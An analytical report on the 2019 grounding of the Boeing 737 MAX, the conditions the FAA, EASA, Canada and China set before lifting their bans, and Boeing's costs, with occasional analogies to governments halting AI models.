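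Trump announced the grounding that afternoon (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*), and the FAA issued its own statement at 3:00 p.m. Boeing said it had recommended suspending the global fleet "out of an abundance of caution" and to reassure the public (FreightWaves, *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*). If Bahrami's account is right, the FAA's safety officials had reached the decision on the evidence, although the president's announcement made it look political.

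US law lets the FAA's administrator issue emergency orders that take effect at once. The order grounding the MAX, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred American airlines from flying it anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for storage, repairs or tests of a new design. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. The order would stand until the FAA withdrew or changed it.

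When the FAA grounded the aircraft, it said that the flight path and the wreckage showed "some similarities" between the crashes, which called for more investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause". EASA had given much the same reason the day before. So the FAA, too, acted on a possibility, although it had asked for more evidence before taking that possibility seriously.

Grounding the aircraft disrupted some US airlines very little. American Airlines flew the MAX on 85 of its 6,700 departures, and United, which used it for about 40 flights a day, expected no significant effect on its operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019).

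### The engineers who wanted to ground it

In April 2023 the inspector general published a review of how the FAA had handled the two crashes. The review found that some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation of the second crash, because they saw similarities with the first. Officials at headquarters and in the Seattle certification office "opted not to do so", according to the inspector general, quoted in AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding*.

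One engineer had drafted a new risk analysis by 12 March, the day of Elwell's statement. The analysis put the risk at more than 13 times what the FAA's guideline allowed, and the chance of another accident within 60 days at 25 percent, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (Shepardson, 2023). The engineer did not finish the analysis and managers did not review it. *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* (The Week) attributes this to a "lack of detailed flight data".

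The FAA had earlier given a different account. In a 2019 statement that appears in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, it said it had completed a new TARAM analysis on 12 March, based on the most likely explanation of the Ethiopian crash. The two accounts may describe different documents. If they describe the same one, the inspector general's account is more credible, because that office read the emails and interviewed the officials. The FAA's version would also be more damaging to the agency, since it would mean the FAA had a finished analysis on the day it said it had no basis for a grounding.

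The draft relied on little data and could easily have been wrong, so it helps to compare it with other estimates of the same risk. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports that the aircraft had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights by the time the FAA grounded it. Airlines were making about 8,600 MAX flights a week, or about 74,000 in 60 days.

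| Basis of the estimate | Chance of a fatal crash within 60 days, with the fleet of March 2019 |
|---|---|
| FAA's December 2018 estimate, with the risk spread evenly over 30 years | About 0.7 percent |
| The aircraft's crash record up to the grounding | About 14 percent |
| FAA engineer's draft of 12 March | 25 percent |

The crash record gives a rough estimate of the risk, because there were only two accidents and the first happened before the directive. But calculating that estimate required no flight recorder data, and it is much closer to the engineer's figure than to the FAA's earlier one. Even if the true risk was half that estimate, it was ten times what the FAA had accepted in December.

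Several headlines, including West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), said that the FAA had "overruled" its engineers. A second AVweb article, *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, instead cites the inspector general's finding that officials waited because they wanted more detailed data. Emails from 10 March onwards support that finding. The two accounts are compatible. Officials turned down a recommendation to ground the aircraft because they wanted more data, but they did so without reviewing the one document that quantified the danger.

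According to CNN (2023), the inspector general also concluded that the FAA's decision "aligned with its typical processes", though those processes were "outdated". The FAA had therefore followed its own rules, but this is weak evidence that the decision was sound, because the rules left so much to the judgment of individual engineers. The FAA had not updated its guidance in more than ten years, and its engineers had not all had the same training. The inspector general's first recommendation was that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, and the FAA agreed.

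### Acting on data

There is a reasonable case for the FAA's rule of acting on data rather than pressure. Aircraft crash for many reasons, and by Tuesday much of the pressure came from authorities that had no more evidence than the FAA. A regulator that follows other regulators can ground safe aircraft for political reasons. It may also find it hard to let them fly again, because it can't easily say what would fix a problem it never identified. The FAA acted on the same day it received the evidence it was waiting for.

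On Tuesday, Britain had taken the opposing view that missing data is itself a reason to stop. This view is easy to push too far, since investigators lack data after almost every crash and nobody grounds a whole fleet each time. But the MAX had a known fault that could cause another crash.

The FAA also had more data than it admitted, and it was wrong to count only flight data. It had found an unsafe condition, judged that a change to the manual would control it for a few months, and estimated the risk numerically. If its December figures were right, another MCAS crash by March was very unlikely. When a second MAX crashed minutes after take-off, the FAA should have suspected those figures at once. It was better placed to do so than regulators in Singapore or London, who did not have the estimate.

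The FAA may have waited because it had more to lose by grounding the aircraft. It would have had to admit that its directive had failed, and perhaps that it had been wrong to certify an aircraft whose inspection it had largely delegated to Boeing. It also depended on Boeing for information, including much of what finally changed its mind. Bahrami had worked from 2013 to 2017 for a trade association that represents Boeing, although he played no part in certifying the MAX. He recalled no conversation with Boeing about the aircraft between the two crashes, but in emails from January 2019 he and Pasztor arranged a call about Lion Air. The Senate Commerce Committee found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

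None of this shows that Boeing or the White House told the FAA to wait, and the emails from that week support the agency's own explanation. The incentive more likely affected how much proof officials wanted. People tend to ask for more evidence of an unwelcome conclusion, and they can do so sincerely. A government that regulates its own country's AI companies could do the same, especially if it learns about their models mainly from the companies.

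A home regulator can also move quickly. In January 2024 the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s within hours of an accident over Portland, Oregon, in which nobody died. A panel had blown out of the side of the aircraft, so it was clear which part had failed.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew what had failed but not whether pilots could cope with it. It could have found out without a second crash by giving ordinary airline crews the directive, putting them in a simulator and making MCAS misfire without warning. If one crew in ten had lost control, the case for a grounding would have been very strong before Christmas 2018. The FAA did schedule simulator sessions for 13 March 2019 at Boeing's training centre in Miami, but their purpose was to judge how much training pilots would need for the new software.

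## What the United States required before flights resumed

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing expected to finish new MCAS software in about six weeks. The FAA did not clear the MAX to carry passengers again until 18 November 2020, two years later. Boeing's first fix only changed when MCAS switched on and how it reset. Tests and reviews then revealed problems that had played no part in either crash, which added to the list of repairs.

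### Why the fix took so long

In March 2019 FAA pilots tried an early version of the new software in simulators. They found no difference in handling between the MAX and the older 737 NG and provisionally decided that pilots needed only ground training, so the work then looked nearly finished.

In June 2019, FAA pilots used a Boeing simulator to test a different fault, a microprocessor failure in one of the MAX's two flight control computers that moved the stabilizer without any command from the crew. The pilots had trouble recovering quickly enough. In its review summary, the FAA (2020) calls this kind of failure "extremely remote", but it could push the nose down just as MCAS had, and the aircraft's safety again depended on how fast the pilots reacted.

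The FAA decided that a safe landing after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This gave the FAA a standard for deciding when to lift the ban. Without such a standard, a government that took an AI model offline could not tell the developer what to fix.

The new standard made the job much bigger. Boeing had to make the two computers check each other, and the FAA reviewed everything connected to the stabilizer. Boeing also wrote a single safety analysis covering all these systems, so FAA staff no longer had to piece the design together from separate documents. The review of the stabilizer controls revealed wires that ran too close together. Then, during a test flight of the revised software, a warning light came on because the two computers were working from slightly different data. Boeing had to change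 the software again.

In January 2020, Boeing reversed its position on training and recommended simulator sessions for all MAX pilots, after tests in which airline pilots had not always followed the right procedures. Boeing had aimed to avoid such training when it designed the aircraft. The FAA reached the same conclusion in September 2020, after trials at London's Gatwick Airport with the Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities.

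The American grounding lasted 616 days, from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020. Some accounts give 619 days, which is the count from the second crash, in Ethiopia. It was the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history, according to *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020). The FAA says its review took more than 22 months, so it must have started by January 2019, before the second crash.

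Much of the delay was worthwhile. If the FAA had lifted the ban as soon as Boeing repaired MCAS, the MAX would have returned to service with the computer and wiring faults still present and with pilots who had never practised for an MCAS failure.

### The conditions

Most of the conditions are in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which replaced the November 2018 directive. The FAA imposed the simulator training separately, through its power over airlines' training programmes.

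| Condition | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors | One false reading triggered MCAS in both crashes |
| MCAS acts once each time the angle gets too high | MCAS kept pushing the nose down after pilots corrected it |
| MCAS stops while pilots can still control the nose with the column alone | Repeated activations moved the stabilizer too far for pilots to hold the nose up |
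| The two flight control computers check each other | A computer fault could move the stabilizer, as in the June 2019 test |
| Mechanics reroute the stabilizer wiring | A short circuit could move the stabilizer |
| New display software | The warning that the sensors disagree did not work on most aircraft |
| Eight new or revised emergency procedures | Crews faced several alarms at once and could not identify the fault |
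| A sensor test on each aircraft | Lion Air's mechanics missed a miscalibrated sensor |
| Simulator training | Pilots had never practised for an MCAS failure |

If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the new software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on. The aircraft may not take off again until mechanics have repaired it. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because two healthy sensors on opposite sides of the nose can disagree slightly in normal flight. On Lion Air flight 610, the sensors differed by about 21 degrees.

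When the two sensor readings are close enough, the software uses the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its previous result. If the sensors read 3 and 7 degrees and the previous result was 4, it uses 4. This limits the effect of a faulty sensor whose reading swings up and down.

MCAS can still run on one sensor, but only when the computers have detected an electrical failure in the other and are ignoring it. The British Airline Pilots Association and Turkey's aviation authority were among those who objected to MCAS staying available after some sensor failures. The FAA replied that the second sensor was extremely unlikely to fail undetected on the same flight, and that even if it did, MCAS would act only once and the pilots could counter it.

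The old MCAS reset whenever a pilot used the electric trim switches, and could push the nose down again five seconds later. The new version resets only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the level that triggers it, and each activation can move the stabilizer at most 2.5 degrees. The software also measures how far the stabilizer has moved since MCAS first acted, and shuts MCAS off while the pilots can still fly level with the control column alone. On flight 610, the crew could not hold altitude even with 103 pounds of force on the column.

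Similarly, each computer calculates its own stabilizer command and compares it with the other computer's. If the two commands differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the mismatch blocks the other's commands. Both computers must now be working before take-off, whereas airlines could previously dispatch a MAX with only one.

The wiring broke a 2007 rule on keeping certain wires apart, which applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s. Mechanics had to reroute wires in 12 areas of each aircraft. One commenter argued that the FAA did not need to order the change on existing aircraft because pilots could handle a short circuit with the emergency procedure. The FAA ordered it because the aircraft did not comply with the rule.

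The new display software shows the sensor warning on every MAX when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The earlier lack of this warning broke another rule, so the House committee's staff were too generous in treating the crashed aircraft as compliant. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a technical paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, classes six of the seven safety issues on the FAA's list as breaches of the design rules; the seventh was about maintenance. If the paper is right, Boeing's and the FAA's checks on the aircraft failed at least as much as the rules did.

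The most important revised procedure is the one for a runaway stabilizer. In addition to continuous movement, it now covers movement that is wrong for the flight conditions, such as the repeated bursts from MCAS.

For the sensor test, mechanics held the vane at known angles and checked the readings. Each aircraft then had to make a flight without passengers, climbing to at least 20,000 feet with its flaps retracted. The flight could reveal general faults in an aircraft that had been parked for a long time, but it did little to test MCAS because the FAA required no special manoeuvres.

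In the simulator, pilots had to see MCAS activate as the aircraft approached a stall, and then recover the aircraft. They also had to handle a runaway stabilizer by turning the trim wheel by hand, and a falsely high angle-of-attack reading at take-off.

The FAA's estimates for the repairs, which covered the software, manual, wiring and sensor test, add up to at most 92 hours of work and $11,610 per aircraft. Most of the 616-day grounding was spent finding out what was wrong, designing the repairs and showing that they worked.

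### How the FAA checked the work

The FAA had delegated most of the original certification tasks to Boeing, but this time it made every decision itself on whether the MCAS changes met the rules. More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full time, and the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it.

The FAA took back the job of judging the evidence, but Boeing still produced the data and did most of the testing. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of company flight and simulator tests and did about 50 hours of its own. Its own tests covered the most dangerous cases. FAA pilots flew the aircraft with MCAS disabled, examined how it behaved near a stall, and measured the force needed to turn the trim wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew had faced very high forces on that wheel because the stabilizer was far out of position and the aircraft was flying too fast.

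Boeing also tested four ordinary airline crews in a simulator, with FAA specialists closely involved and European and Canadian officials watching. Each crew faced at least four of seven failures without being told what to do. In one, a sensor was wrong by 40 degrees, and in another, a vane broke off during take-off. The test was much closer to real conditions than the assumptions behind the original design were. But four crews are too few to reliably reveal an uncommon mistake. If one crew in ten would fail, all four would still pass about 66 percent of the time. The redesign protects better than the test does, because pilots no longer have to react within seconds.

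The FAA also asked a Technical Advisory Board to review the new MCAS. The board's members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a Transportation Department research centre and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original certification. The board wanted some problems fixed before the aircraft flew again, and Boeing and the FAA resolved all of them.

Before the crashes, Boeing employees could issue airworthiness certificates for individual new aircraft on the FAA's behalf. For every MAX built since the grounding, the FAA issued the certificate itself, and its inspectors examined each aircraft in person (FAA, 2020). Airlines had to carry out the repairs required by the directive on aircraft already delivered. Flights did not resume on 18 November, because the FAA first had to approve each US airline's new training programme (AIN, *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max*, 2020).

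### The objections

The FAA published a draft of the directive on 6 August 2020 and received about 230 comments, mostly from individuals. The comments changed very little in the final version, which corrected errors in two emergency procedures and clarified some instructions to mechanics but left the design the same.

Relatives of the people killed on flight 302 wanted Boeing to remove MCAS. They and many others, including commenters who gave detailed engineering arguments, also said that two sensors were not enough. A computer comparing two sensors can detect that one is wrong but not which one, while a third sensor would let it reject the odd reading and keep MCAS running.

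The FAA answered the demand for a third sensor by saying that MCAS did not need to keep running. MCAS only gives the control column the feel that US rules require, and if it fails, the pilots can still push the nose down, continue the flight and land. The FAA argued that a system needs a backup only if losing it would prevent a safe landing, so it is enough for MCAS to switch itself off. This is a good answer as long as the aircraft flies safely without MCAS, and the FAA said its flight tests had shown that it does.

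The relatives could not check this for themselves. They asked for the data behind the decision, but the FAA refused because Boeing had marked it proprietary and US law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets. The FAA added that manufacturers might share less with it if it published their data. That risk is real, but the relatives had good reason not to take the agency's word. Michael Stumo, whose daughter was killed on flight 302, argued in Senate testimony that there was "no excuse" for letting the MAX fly after the Lion Air crash (*Statement of Michael Stumo*, 2020). The best outside check came from foreign authorities, which received the same Boeing data as the FAA and made their own findings.

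A false sensor reading can also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The noise and movement make it harder to think, so pilots' unions wanted a procedure for silencing the shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulator runs. Pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling the wrong breaker could create new hazards. The FAA therefore had good reason to reject the procedure, but its tests did not show that pilots should have to put up with a false alarm, since a switch within easy reach would have avoided these problems.

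The FAA had allowed Boeing to keep the 737's old cockpit alerting system on the MAX without meeting all of the newer rules on alerts. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, a union that also represents FAA engineers, objected to this exemption and wanted the post-crash changes to comply in full. The FAA replied that the system had a good record on the 737 NG and that the agency had no factual basis for requiring a new one.

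The FAA declined to answer comments about its own or Boeing's competence and motives because they did not concern the specific fault that the directive addressed. This kept its response within the directive's legal scope but did nothing to restore trust. When the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, expressed "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft, victims' relatives and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still criticised the review and the agency's close ties to Boeing, Flying reported.

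### The reform law and the MAX 10

Congress responded to some of these complaints in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The FAA had already lifted the ban by then, so the law did not affect the return to service.

The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and the assumptions behind them. For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates a decision on compliance. The FAA must also approve the Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and the law protects those employees from interference by their managers. These provisions address the main failures in the original certification of MCAS, but the manufacturer's employees still do much of the certification work.

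Other parts of the law took years to put into effect. In February 2024 an expert panel created under it reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Later that year the FAA completed a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to run formal systems for finding and managing safety risks.

The law also barred the FAA from approving a new airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern cockpit alerting system. Boeing had not yet won approval for the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and a new system would have made their cockpits different from those of the other versions. Congress exempted them just before the deadline. In return, it required a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings. Commenters had asked for both features in 2020, but the FAA had refused.

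Airlines must also add these features to older MAX aircraft, but their three-year deadline starts only when the FAA certifies the MAX 10. In September 2026 the FAA delayed the MAX 10 over a software fault. Any delay in certifying it gives airlines longer to fly the older aircraft without these features.

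## How Europe, Canada and China set their own conditions

The United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia, India, Indonesia and China all grounded the MAX between 11 and 13 March 2019. Each lifted its ban on a different date, and Indonesia was last, 405 days after the United States.

### The review of the FAA's certification

In 2019 the FAA invited other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The resulting Joint Authorities Technical Review published its findings that October in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the team of 28 people from the FAA, NASA and the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX. The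 team met for four weeks in all and spent two weeks reviewing certification records at Boeing.

Its most damaging finding was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The FAA office overseeing Boeing seemed to have too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the aircraft. The FAA as a whole had very few experts on how pilots interact with machines.

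The team thought delegation could be safe if the FAA supervised it properly. The FAA's rule for modified aircraft lets a manufacturer certify unchanged parts of an old design to old standards, and some of the standards for the MAX dated from 1967. The FAA had followed this rule, but the rule led it to check each change separately, without checking how the changes would work together. An FAA approval could therefore be correct under the FAA's own procedures and still give a foreign authority little evidence of whether the aircraft was safe.

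AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators, but they mainly gave other authorities published evidence for a decision some had already made, to stop relying on the FAA. EASA had told the FAA six months earlier that it would do its own review, and the FAA had not asked the team behind the findings for advice on when flights should resume. In September 2019 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told members of the European Parliament that foreign authorities would very likely want "a second opinion" after the FAA's, and said, "It was not like this a year ago" (AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019)).

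### Europe's four conditions

EASA wrote to the FAA on 1 April 2019, less than three weeks after the grounding. According to the BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety*, it set four conditions:

- EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, with "no delegation" to the FAA.
- EASA would carry out a broader, independent review of the design.
- Investigators had to understand both crashes well enough.
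- Crews had to have adequate training.

The second condition was the most contentious, because it covered systems that an EU-US agreement left to the FAA. Ky admitted that it was "not very popular with our American colleagues". In public, though, an FAA spokesperson said that each government would decide for itself whether to let the aircraft fly. So the FAA accepted that it could end the grounding only for the United States. If many governments banned an AI system separately, its developer would likewise have to satisfy each of them, whatever its home government decided.

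About 20 EASA experts worked on the MAX for roughly 20 months. EASA could not do this for every imported aircraft. Ky said that even with 800 staff it could not examine every software analysis from the European companies it oversees. He insisted only that EASA see and validate whatever was critical to safety.

EASA's broader review found more problems with Boeing's methods than with the aircraft. EASA pilots tested a series of failures in a simulator, and some results did not match those in Boeing's documents. EASA also checked Boeing's hazard assessments for six systems. It found nothing unsafe, but the assessments were poor enough that it questioned whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. EASA wrote in its January 2021 report on the return to service that the weaknesses in how Boeing developed MCAS "were not an isolated case".

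EASA's flight tests supported the FAA's disputed position that the MAX remained stable and could land safely with MCAS off. EASA also concluded that the aircraft needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control, despite earlier suggestions that it might have complied without it.

The third condition left EASA some discretion. Ethiopia had not finished its investigation when EASA approved the aircraft on 27 January 2021, but EASA decided that the interim report explained the crash well enough.

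### Where Europe differed from the FAA

EASA had endorsed the FAA's directive of November 2018, but it declined to adopt the one that ended the American grounding and wrote its own. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021) notes, paragraph by paragraph, how it compares with the FAA's. Of the eight steps EASA required on each grounded aircraft, four match the FAA's, three differ in detail, and one is new.

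The new step was to put coloured caps on the stick shaker's circuit breakers so that pilots could find them and silence a false stall warning. The FAA had rejected this procedure partly because pilots might pull the wrong breaker. The caps make that less likely, but they don't make the breakers easier to reach. EASA accepted that drawback because its simulator sessions had shown that a failed angle-of-attack sensor gave crews too much to do. Both authorities had test results to support their positions, but they disagreed about which danger was worse.

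EASA also prohibited RNP AR approaches, a type of precision approach in which the aircraft follows a narrow path that may run close to mountains or other obstacles. Boeing had not properly tested how a sensor failure would affect these approaches. EASA tested this in a simulator, and the results did not fully meet its standard. EASA's *Safety Directive 2021-01 R1* (2021) explains that after such a failure, a crew might have no way to keep the aircraft within the permitted distance of its path. When EASA (2020) proposed its conditions, it expected this restriction to be short-term.

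EASA also made a smaller change to the limit on how close to the ground pilots may leave the autopilot on. The original limit was based on pilots noticing a fault within half a second, but EASA allowed them a full second.

EASA's *Safety Directive 2021-01* (2021) required foreign airlines to meet equivalent conditions to fly the MAX into the EU, so the European terms also applied to an American airline's flights to Paris. However, EASA could not reopen all of Europe's airspace alone. Some member states had issued their own bans in 2019 and had not yet lifted them when EASA acted, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

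These differences are modest after 20 months of independent work, and the required pilot training was broadly the same. But EASA had more influence than the differences suggest. It worked alongside the FAA and Boeing throughout, so Boeing could build European demands into the common repair before anyone published a list of conditions. For instance, Ky said EASA's wider review led to the wiring change, which the FAA also required.

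### Canada

Canada was in the same working group as the FAA, EASA and Brazil. Some Canadian specialists wanted to go further than the group did. In November 2019 Jim Marko, a Transport Canada manager, suggested in an email to other regulators that Boeing remove MCAS altogether. Transport Canada did not adopt this as its position.

Transport Canada approved the design changes on 17 December 2020, issued its directive on 18 January 2021 and reopened Canadian airspace to the MAX two days later. It set its own training requirements and, like EASA, let pilots silence the stick shaker when it went off falsely. The regulator had said that the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) adds that Canada made the company develop a proper switch for silencing it.

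### The promised sensor safeguard

EASA also asked Boeing to consider a third angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing decided against it because separate computers on the 737 read separate sensors, and adding another would take a lot of engineering. EASA accepted that no rule required one, FlightGlobal reported, and agreed to a plan for software to monitor the two existing sensors. Boeing proposed to develop the software within two years, build it into the MAX 10 from the start and then add it to older aircraft.

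The finished system has five monitors, which check whether each sensor is behaving as it should at a given moment. Once an aircraft has taken off and gained speed, for example, the sensors should read close to zero, so one that reads about 20 degrees too high, as a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 did, ought to fail the check. Another monitor looks for signs of a bird strike, which can turn the vane to a very high angle and cut off its heating current. On flight 302, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3.

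When a sensor fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and shows the pilots which side has failed. This largely answers the main argument for a third sensor. Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* calls the system a third source of angle-of-attack data, although the aircraft still has only two vanes.

Boeing searched several million flight records and says the monitors would have caught every sensor failure in them. This is good evidence about kinds of failure that have already happened, but the monitors might miss a new kind. In that case, the pilots would have the switch.

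The safeguard took much longer than two years. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reports that the US law making it compulsory also required Boeing to pay for it. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after deciding that the software fault behind the September delay was not a safety concern. That certification started the law's deadlines. New MAX aircraft must have the safeguards from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). After that, the law bars airlines from flying a MAX without them (Federal Register, 2025).

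That final deadline falls almost nine years after EASA let the aircraft return. EASA had reason to accept the delay, since it considered the repaired MAX safe without the extra system. But it gave up its strongest leverage when it lifted the ban, and the US Congress later set a binding deadline for the whole fleet. An authority that ends a halt in return for a promised improvement should first set a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

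### How long each ban lasted

| Authority | Order | Approval | Days between | Conditions beyond the FAA's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 616 | Not applicable |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | 679 | Pilots may silence a false stick shaker; own training requirements |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 687 | Pilots may silence a false stick shaker; no RNP AR approaches; stricter autopilot limit |
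| Australia | 12 March 2019 | 26 February 2021 | 717 | None; it accepted the FAA's requirements |
| India | 12 March 2019 | 26 August 2021 | 898 | No major change to the design |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | 28 December 2021 | 1,023 | Government inspection of the aircraft before flights |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | 997 (1,404 to the first passenger flight by a Chinese airline) | Separate Chinese approval of the design changes and training |

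Canada and the EU added the most conditions, but both approved the aircraft within ten weeks of the FAA because they had been testing the repairs with it all along. Brazil, the fourth member of the group, approved it even sooner, and its airline Gol flew the first paying passengers on 9 December 2020. India and Indonesia added few new conditions but took much longer.

Australia could accept the FAA's terms at little risk to its own airlines, since none of them flew the MAX. Its decision also shows that the FAA still had some authority. Australia had taken part in the joint review and knew how badly the first certification had gone, but it was satisfied with the second.

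### China's approval

The CAAC announced three principles for ending its ban. It had to approve the design changes, pilots had to receive full and effective training, and the crash investigations had to reach clear conclusions and lead to effective improvements. EASA's conditions were similar, but it also wanted a broader design review.

China had taken part in the joint review but was not in the group of four that worked on the return to service. On 1 March 2021, a month after EASA's approval, Dong Zhiyi, a deputy head of the CAAC, said that Boeing had to address China's major safety concerns before test flights could begin. Boeing flew a MAX to China for tests that August. On 2 December the CAAC issued a directive that accepted the repairs as adequate and listed what airlines had to do before carrying passengers.

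At that point Ethiopia had not published its final report, which came out in December 2022. If China's third principle meant that both investigations had to be finished, the CAAC did not follow it. More likely, the CAAC decided, as EASA had, that investigators already knew enough.

There are grounds to suspect that China held back its approval to put pressure on the United States. The trade dispute had continued under President Joe Biden, and in September 2021 his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, accused Beijing of preventing Chinese airlines from buying Boeing aircraft. The approval came about two weeks after Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, held a video summit. China also had by far the largest grounded fleet among the authorities that approved the plane later, which should have given it a reason to hurry.

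The length of China's review is not good evidence that politics delayed it. Indonesia grounded the MAX on the same day as China, had no comparable dispute with Washington, and took 26 days longer to approve it. India took only 99 days less than China. An authority outside the working group could evidently need two and a half years or more without any political motive, particularly during a pandemic. Chinese airlines also had spare aircraft to use at home because most international routes were closed. Politics may still have added some months to the Chinese review.

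Chinese airlines then waited another 407 days before they flew passengers on the MAX. The pandemic explains this second wait better than the ban or the work needed to modify aircraft and train pilots. That work doesn't take 407 days, and the ban no longer kept the MAX out, since Mongolia's national airline flew one to Guangzhou in October 2022. China's lockdowns sharply reduced air travel in 2022, and in March of that year a China Eastern 737-800, an older model without MCAS, crashed and killed 132 people. China Southern resumed MAX flights on 13 January 2023, five days after China ended quarantine for arriving travellers.

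### Deliveries and the trade dispute

Trade politics had a much clearer effect on the delivery of new aircraft. Boeing did not deliver another MAX to a Chinese airline until January 2024, a year after China Southern resumed flying the ones it already had. Safety concerns do not explain this delay well, because the CAAC had already approved the type. The delivery also came less than three weeks after a panel blew out of a MAX 9 over Portland, when China would have been unlikely to drop a safety objection.

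Some later delays did have a technical reason. Deliveries paused for several weeks in 2024 while the CAAC reviewed the batteries in the cockpit voice recorders. The interruption of April 2025 came from a trade dispute, and nobody had claimed that the aircraft was unsafe. The United States had raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China answered with 125 percent. Chinese airlines stopped accepting Boeing aircraft, reportedly on government instructions, though the tariff alone gave them a strong commercial reason to refuse. Boeing flew several finished jets back from China to the United States. Both governments cut their tariffs in May, and deliveries resumed in June without any change to the aircraft.

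The United States and China now treat Boeing sales as a matter for diplomacy. American senators from both parties pressed Chinese officials to go ahead with a purchase before a planned summit with President Trump, according to ch-aviation's *US senators push China on Boeing order*. In May 2026 the two governments agreed on at least 200 aircraft, worth an estimated $17 billion to $19 billion, but they signed no formal contract in Beijing.

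By July that agreement was in trouble. China wanted a guaranteed long-term supply of engine parts and maintenance so that the United States could not later cut off support for the aircraft, according to *Boeing's 200-Jet China Order Reportedly 'Falling Apart' In Standoff Over Engine Parts* (2026). The White House replied that maintenance was not part of the deal. Beijing's worry was reasonable, because airliners need a steady supply of certified parts, and the country that makes them could gradually ground another country's fleet by withholding them, without issuing a safety order.

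China has nevertheless been carrying out the purchase in stages, according to *Boeing-Chef dämpft Erwartungen vor Trump-Xi-Treffen*, an article on the German news site airliners.de. On 24 November 2026 Xiamen Airlines agreed to buy 50 MAX 8s at a substantial discount to their list price of about $7.4 billion (Ma 2026, *Xiamen Airlines to buy 50 Boeing jets at substantial discount*). The order still needs official approval in China, and Boeing is not due to deliver the first aircraft until 2031.

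## What the halt cost and what it left running

The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, not counting lost sales. Airlines lost much less, because Boeing compensated them and they had other aircraft to fly. The grounding did not stop Boeing from building the MAX or developing new versions of it.

### Boeing's losses

In March 2019 the MAX brought in about a third of Boeing's airliner sales, and customers had 4,636 more on order. The grounding stopped deliveries, which delayed an estimated $1.8 billion of revenue each month.

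Boeing (2020) reported that its revenue fell from $101.1 billion in 2018 to $76.6 billion in 2019. The company went from a profit of $10.5 billion to a loss of $636 million, its first annual loss since 1997, and its debt roughly doubled to $27.3 billion.

Boeing estimated its extra costs from the MAX at $18.6 billion, according to CBS News' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997 as 737 Max costs rise*. Aviation Week's *Boeing Reports First Annual Financial Loss In A Generation* lists $8.2 billion to compensate customers, $5.2 billion in higher production costs and $4 billion for a factory that would stand idle and then restart slowly. These add up to only $17.4 billion. The production figure is probably too low, since the increases Boeing announced during 2019 total about $6.2 billion.

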